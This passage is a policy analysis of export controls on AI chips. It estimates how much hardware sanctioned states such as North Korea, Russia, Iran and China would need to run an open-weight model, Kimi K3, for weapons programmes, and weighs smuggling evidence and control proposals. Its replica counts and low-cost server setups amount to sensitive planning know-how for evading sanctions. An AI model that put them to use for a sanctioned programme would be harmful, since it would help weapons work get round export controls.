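Iran's universities produce strong engineers, although many emigrate. Electricity is a bigger constraint than staff, and shortages in the summers of 2024 and 2025 forced the government to close offices and cut power supplies to industry. As in North Korea, such shortages would hamper a large data centre more than a single server at a military site.

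### China and the scale of smuggling

Unlike the other three, China has several legal sources of chips. Its companies can buy Huawei's Ascend accelerators at home, apply for H200s under the January rule and, at least until November, rent chips abroad. China also has by far the largest documented trade in smuggled chips.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled goods directly, so the estimate relies on press reports, sellers' claims and trade figures.

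Later findings make the bottom of the range look too low. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that is more than 30,000 chips. Criminal cases involve smaller amounts. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a businessman and his Texas company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, exported or intended for export within about eight months. At the same price, that is about 5,000 chips. Singapore prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with fraud over servers worth about $390 million.

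The table sets the quantities side by side.

| Destination | Hardware | Quantity | Evidence | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | P100, RTX 2070 | at least one of each | scientists' own papers | firm, but only a minimum |
| Russia | A100 | about 4,600 | owners' figures and the TOP500 list | firm as of 2021 |
| Russia | Dell AI servers | 1,111 (up to 8,900 chips) | customs records | firm for servers, likely for chips |
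| Iran | Simorgh supercomputer | 0.56 petaflops | government statement | weak |
| China | smuggled AI chips, 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | estimate from mixed sources | order of magnitude |
| China | H100 and H200 | about 5,000, including attempts | guilty pleas | firm for value, calculated for chips |

A single copy of K3 needs sixteen H200s, about 1/9,000 of the chips in the central estimate for China. A control that stopped 99% of such a flow would seriously hurt a company trying to train a frontier model, but it would still let through enough chips to run dozens of copies of K3.

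That comparison doesn't apply directly to North Korea. China has thousands of companies with legitimate business abroad, an enormous market for the chips and data centres waiting to install them. North Korea has few traders, whom several intelligence services watch closely, and its neighbours are legally required to stop the goods. But it needs very little hardware. The record shows that it has obtained old chips, and no public evidence rules out a small shipment of new ones. Russia's case is easier to judge because the Dell shipments alone would hold a few hundred copies of K3.

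### Dependence on models from abroad

Sanctioned states rely on other countries to train and publish the models, so restricting China's access to chips may affect them more than restricting their own. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its overseas chips entirely. The new American rule on remote access targets those chips. If the rule works, a North Korean laboratory would get its next large model later.

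Moonshot's forecast may be biased, because the company has reason to stress the damage if it wants the rule relaxed and to play it down if it wants to reassure investors. BIS will also consider licence applications individually, so complete loss of access is the worst outcome for Moonshot rather than the expected one.

Other developers would fill part of the gap. Mistral and Meta published models with about a trillion parameters in October, and neither company depends on Chinese access to chips. Their models are weaker than K3.1 Pro, but a laboratory that can't get sixteen H200s might prefer them because they are smaller.

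Russia depends least on foreign models. Sber published the weights of a 702-billion-parameter model in November 2025 and says it trained the model from scratch. Even so, Yandex, which has thousands of accelerators, started one of its main models, YandexGPT 5 Pro, from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, evidently because this was cheaper than training one from scratch. North Korea could not train a comparable model from scratch on its P100s.

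Such a delay affects only future models, so it matters mainly in work against an opponent who is also improving. American agencies also use closed models, and a shortage in China would not slow the development of those models.

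## Estimating a state programme's inference demand against its supply

Records of smuggled servers and old graphics cards show what hardware sanctioned states might have, but not how much inference a weapons programme would use. No government publishes how many tokens its weapons engineers use, so the three cases here assume a staff, a workload and a model (Kimi K3). They count only the tokens K3 writes, including its reasoning, and exclude the separate load of reading prompts.

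### Fifty specialists

If 50 specialists each use K3 to generate 200,000 tokens a day, or 40 answers of 5,000 tokens, the group needs 10 million tokens a day, an average of about 116 a second. The sixteen H200s in the deployment report on Moonshot AI's page generated about 147 tokens a second with 54 requests at once, so one replica could roughly supply the whole group.

The replica would have to run day and night to generate the 10 million tokens. In eight hours it generates only 4.2 million, or 85,000 for each specialist. If all the specialists send requests at once, a 5,000-token answer takes half an hour, so they would have to leave longer jobs running overnight. A laboratory that wanted all 10 million tokens within office hours would need three replicas.

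One recorded session gives a rough check on the assumed figure of 200,000. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, reports a K3 coding session that cost $7.18. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million tokens written, so the session produced at most 480,000 tokens, and fewer if input made up much of the bill. The assumption therefore seems about right for someone who uses a coding agent once or twice a day, and generous for someone who only asks questions.

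At Moonshot's price, the output for all 50 specialists would cost $150 a day, which would make the programme a very small customer for a commercial provider.

### Four analysts with one server

Four analysts with the same habits need 800,000 tokens a day, or about 9 a second. A well-tuned hybrid server, with the model's experts in ordinary memory and the rest on two gaming cards, might run K3 at 10 to 15 tokens a second for one user. That would be enough if the analysts used the server one at a time, with their work spread across all 24 hours.

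This estimate extrapolates from smaller models. The fastest reported run of K3 on a comparable machine produced about 4 tokens a second, or 350,000 a day, which is not quite enough for two of the analysts. The analysts could instead run DeepSeek-R1, an older and weaker model, at the 21.5 tokens a second that Wang and colleagues measured, which would give them more than twice the tokens they need.

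### A thousand agents

An agent that writes 20 tokens a second continuously produces 1.7 million a day, nearly nine times as many as a specialist. A thousand such agents need 20,000 tokens a second. At 147 tokens a second per replica, that takes about 136 replicas, or 2,200 H200s.

Those 2,200 chips could produce 20,000 tokens a second in total, but not 20 for each of 1,000 agents. Each of the 136 replicas reaches 147 tokens a second only with 54 requests running at once, so the system would better suit about 7,300 agents that each need fewer than 3 tokens a second. With a thousand agents, each replica would handle only seven or eight requests. In the user's test, eight simultaneous requests produced a total of 44 tokens a second, so the whole system would produce about 6,000. Even a single request ran at only 16.8 tokens a second, so no agent could reach 20.

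Agents that each need 20 tokens a second require a different set-up. NVIDIA's recipe for H200s gives each user about 40 tokens a second but produces only 3.5 per chip, so a thousand agents would need about 5,700 chips. Its tuned GB300 system produces 91 tokens a second per chip, so the same agents would need about 220. Those 220 chips would cost about $22 million over five years at SemiAnalysis' rates, which a state could afford if it found a willing seller.

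Estimates of what agents need also depend on which tokens are counted. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, describes tests by the British and American governments. The news site Forkast, apparently describing this assessment, reports that K3 completed a full simulated attack in one of ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens. If the limit covers only what the model writes, a single attempt could use as many tokens as the fifty specialists do in ten days. But token limits for agents often include everything the model reads, most of which is earlier text held in the cache. SemiAnalysis' agent tests had about 200 input tokens for each token written. At that ratio, only about half a million of the 100 million tokens would be written, which sixteen H200s could do for a single user in a little over eight hours.

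### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the fifty-specialist case. A replica is again sixteen H200s at the user's untuned speeds.

| Change | Tokens written per day | Replicas needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 0.8 |
| All the work falls within eight hours | 10 million | 2.4 |
| 200 specialists | 40 million | 3.2 |
| Every prompt contains a 200,000-token manual | 10 million | about 7 |
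| 71,000 tokens per task | 142 million | 11 |
| Each specialist runs 20 agents without a break | 1.7 billion | 136 |

The figure of 71,000 tokens is based on the assumption that K3 writes about as much as its successor, K3.1 Pro, for an average task in Artificial Analysis' index, which includes office work and coding. An engineer who gives K3 that kind of task 40 times a day needs 14 times as many tokens as one who asks it questions.

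Long prompts reduce output mainly because they fill the cache. The H200 replica's cache holds about 309,000 tokens, enough for 54 short conversations but only one that includes the equipment manual. With one conversation at a time, output falls from 147 tokens a second to about 17. Processing the manual is a much smaller problem, since sixteen H200s at half their full arithmetic speed would take about nine seconds. The laboratory could recover most of the lost output by retrieving a few relevant passages instead of loading whole manuals, or by using LMSYS's method of storing different parts of the cache on different chips.

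Desktop machines would take far longer to process input text. Four Mac Studios with M3 Ultra chips would need about 12 hours to process one manual for each of the 50 specialists.

Better chips and software reduce the hardware needed by about as much as longer tasks increase it. Eight GB300s, half of NVIDIA's tuned system, generate 730 tokens a second, and a sixth of that output could supply the fifty specialists. Each GB300 generates about ten times as many tokens a second as each of the H200s.

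The number of agents has by far the largest effect on demand, but it is the easiest to change. A programme with chips for 50 agents will run 50, and nobody outside the programme has a good estimate of how much it would gain from another 950. Agents also spend part of their time waiting for software to finish running. If the thousand agents generated tokens only a tenth of the time, they would need 2,000 tokens a second, or about 14 replicas.

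### Training compared with inference

The usual formula for the computation needed to train a model is

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations run each token through the model, and the other four calculate how to adjust the weights. K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, that took about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, which agrees with the estimate of about 2 × 10^25 given earlier for the largest Chinese training runs.

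The 30 trillion figure is a guess based on earlier models. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion tokens for that model, and Moonshot trained its successor on about 15 trillion more, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a much smaller model trained on 17.5 trillion, while Meituan used over 35 trillion for LongCat-2.0. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, which can take a lot of compute.

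Writing a token takes 2 operations per active parameter, so the fifty specialists' 3.65 billion tokens a year take about 7.6 × 10^20 operations. Training took about 25,000 times as many. With 17.5 trillion training tokens, the ratio would still be about 14,000. Including input would lower the ratio more, to about 9,000 if each specialist also had K3 read a new manual every day.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in hardware, because chips do far less arithmetic per hour when generating text than when training. At 147 tokens a second, sixteen H200s use only about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity, while a good training run might use 40%. Training K3 at that level would take about 13 million H200-hours, and a year of the fifty specialists' work takes about 110,000. Training therefore takes about 120 times as much chip time as a year of this inference, although it takes 25,000 times as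 much arithmetic. Better inference software would widen the gap in chip time.

A laboratory cannot make up for a shortage of chips by training more slowly. Training K3 requires roughly 45 terabytes of memory, and sixteen H200s have about 2.3. Even with enough memory, they would need over 90 years. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller training run by the South Korean company SKT. SKT planned to train a model with 33 billion active parameters on 8.2 trillion tokens in about 70 days, using 512 B200s. By the formula, K3 took 11.5 times as much computation, so the same chips would need more than two years to train it.

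Training also requires the chips to work together. They process a batch of text and combine the adjustments each has calculated for the weights before starting the next batch. AliceAI's developers used batches of 33 million tokens, so training took about 530,000 consecutive steps. Sending one full set of adjustments for a model of K3's size between two sites would take more than an hour over a 10-gigabit connection. Some training methods exchange adjustments less often, but developers still train the largest models on closely linked chips.

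Inference is much easier to divide than training. Replicas don't need to communicate with each other, so a state can put them in different cities and buy them in different years. If a chip fails, its replica stops and a few users have to repeat their questions. If power is short, the operator can stop for the night and process the queue in the morning. Each replica still needs the same amount of memory and fast links between its chips.

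### Free weights and their running costs

The argument that hardware won't hold back a small weapons programme rests on four claims: the weights are free, a small team needs few tokens, the programme can get enough machines, and it can tolerate slow answers. The last two are connected, since a programme that accepts slower answers needs fewer machines.

The claim about weights undermines a long-standing argument for controlling chips. Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, made that argument in a 2023 interview. As Wiblin and Harris (2023) summarise it in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, anyone can easily copy algorithms and data, while chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers and that several people cannot use at once. When a developer publishes weights, anyone can copy the result of months of computation on thousands of chips as easily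 as any other file. Heim made a similar point about theft in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, when he said that people who steal a model's weights no longer need the GPUs that trained it.

In commentary on K3, Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that open-weight models are not free, because running one costs money in proportion to use. Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* says nobody can offer users frontier AI without computing power for inference, however good the model is. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says Moonshot itself lacked computing power and had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch.

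This objection is convincing for a company whose costs rise with its number of customers, but much weaker for a laboratory, which knows how many engineers it has and can make them wait. Sixteen H200s cost a large cloud company about $175,000 a year to own, and even several times that would be small for a state weapons programme.

### Whether a small team's demand stays small

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives the best general reason to doubt that it does in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Developers increasingly improve results by having a model compute for longer on each question instead of training a larger one. Ord cites an estimate that using 10 times as much computation on a question can help as much as using 3 to 10 times more in training, until the gains level off after a few factors of ten. Having the weights is worth less if the best results depend on heavy use of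 chips.

Ord concludes that open-weight models would become "somewhat" less important. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, stated the effect without "somewhat". Ord also makes an exception for an actor who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as someone seeking information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. That actor may gain from the trend, because more models could reach the required level with enough computation.

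If the fifty specialists used 100 times as many tokens on every question, they would need 1 billion a day and about 79 replicas. If they did so for only one question in 100, their demand would double to about 20 million a day, and two replicas would be enough. Using 10,000 times the usual number of tokens on a single question would take 50 million tokens, which one replica could generate in four days if the software can divide the question into many parallel attempts. A single continuous chain of reasoning of that length would take over a month and far exceed K3's million-token context.

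Ord says extra computation helps most where software can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming, or where a task takes many steps. For example, an engineer can run 50 versions of a simulation program and keep the one that passes its tests. But if only a physical experiment can show which of 50 suggestions is right, generating more mostly gives the engineer more suggestions to read.

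K3 may also need a lot of computation to match its published scores. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the model as slow, says it appears to use many tokens, and notes that Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort. The user with the H200s measured speed at low effort. A laboratory that used those speeds to plan its hardware and Moonshot's scores to predict performance would overestimate the model's speed, its performance, or both.

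### Competition for the machines

Forkast argues that K3's size is a form of governance because it limits the model to well-resourced actors. This holds to some extent for criminals and small groups, but governments generally have the resources to run the model, though some have far more hardware than others.

National figures overstate how many accelerators a country's weapons laboratories have, because banks, internet companies, the security services and the armed forces want the same chips, and some of them bought the machines. In Russia this hardly affects the fifty specialists, whose sixteen chips are about 0.2% of the 8,900 that the Dell servers shipped from India could hold. A thousand agents on untuned H200s would take a quarter of those 8,900 chips, enough for other ministries to notice.

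North Korea is a harder case. No hardware publicly known to be there could run K3 well. Holding the weights alone would take about a hundred P100s, the best chip named in North Korean scientists' papers. If the country obtained a single suitable server, its missile engineers might have to share it with the hackers whose thefts help pay for such purchases. The missile programme probably has enough political weight to get priority, but this is a judgement about North Korean politics that can't be derived from token counts.

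The demand estimate still makes the claim about supply easier to defend. The fifty specialists need two ordinary eight-chip servers, and the analysts need one high-memory machine. Much larger shipments have reached other embargoed buyers, so anyone who argues that a lack of hardware will stop these groups has to explain how controls would keep out one or two machines.

### Slow answers and compressed models

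A laboratory can tolerate delay in some work but not in all of it. Suppose an engineer has to correct an agent ten times before its program works, and each attempt takes 5,000 tokens. The ten attempts take about five hours on the fully loaded H200s, and 15 minutes at the 56 tokens a second per user that NVIDIA's tuned GB300s reach. The longer delay would rarely be decisive for a project that lasts years, but a team that has to respond to an attack the same afternoon could not wait five hours.

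Low precision is a more serious objection, because waiting does not restore knowledge that compression has removed. The fifty specialists avoid this problem because sixteen H200s can hold K3 at its published precision. If the four analysts' server has less than about 1.6 terabytes of memory, they would have to use either a compressed K3, which may have lost rare technical facts, or a smaller model, which may never have learned them.

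Compression can also slow the work down, because compressed models tend to reason at greater length. If K3 wrote 60% more, as one 3-bit model did in Lian and colleagues' experiments, a 5,000-token answer would grow to 8,000 tokens. At 4 tokens a second, the analysts would wait 33 minutes for it instead of 21, and they would also have to check it more carefully. Slow output is therefore easier to accept from a machine that can hold the full model than from the cheap machines that are most likely to produce it.

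### Proposals to control inference hardware

In *Ban the H20*, Venkat Somala argues that US export controls concentrate on training hardware and miss chips that are good at inference. His main example is NVIDIA's H20, which had fallen below the control thresholds despite its fast memory. Somala also notes that China's computing infrastructure is fragmented, which has historically been a disadvantage. Fragmentation hinders inference much less than training, so the shift towards inference he describes would help China.

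The US government blocked sales of the H20 in 2025 and then reversed the decision. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America is better off if China depends on US-designed chips than if it has none of them. Mowshowitz disagrees, calling it suicidal to respond to good Chinese models by selling China the chips to run them and build better ones.

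Both sides of that dispute are talking about large-volume sales to China. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas (2025) says China still faces "stubborn compute bottlenecks in inference scaling and deployment". A country serving hundreds of millions of people can face such bottlenecks while a single laboratory there has all the compute it needs.

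The fifty specialists and the thousand agents also fall on opposite sides of a threshold in American rules. The specialists' sixteen H200s have a combined TPP of about 250,000, which is 2% of the 12 million at which the November rule on remote access applies. The agents would exceed that threshold on 2,200 H200s and slightly exceed it on 220 GB300s. The AI Diffusion Rule, now rescinded, would have let buyers in most countries order up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence if they notified BIS, and the specialists need less than 1% of that. Harithas notes that licence applications for Iran, North Korea and Russia faced a presumption of denial whatever the size, so the rule's weak point would have been resale from other countries.

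One response is to track individual chips. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Heim described checking a chip's location by timing signals between it and computers in known places. Another participant, the policy consultant Jimmy Goodrich, said industry had reacted coolly to an earlier government suggestion to build controls into chips. A chip on an air-gapped network could not respond to the signals, so the check would show only that it was missing. That might deter companies from reselling chips, but it would not stop the missing chip from running K3.

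Regulators could also lower the thresholds until they covered desktop machines. Heim expected that Apple's largest chips might one day reach the existing thresholds, and asked about people linking many small Macs into a cluster. He called export controls a blunt tool that affects more products as more of them become AI products. To cover the M3 Ultra today, BIS would have to cut its main threshold from 4,800 to about 800, which would also cover gaming cards from 2020. Even then, a hybrid server would keep most of K3 in ordinary memory modules, which companies everywhere buy for databases.

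Ord expects chip export controls, data-centre monitoring and checks on cloud customers all to become less effective as inference becomes more important, because more suppliers can provide it and the machines need not be in one place. Harithas warned that the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights gave developers in many countries a reason to publish their weights, because the rule restricted closed weights trained on American chips but exempted published ones. That would have left more models for a sanctioned laboratory to download.
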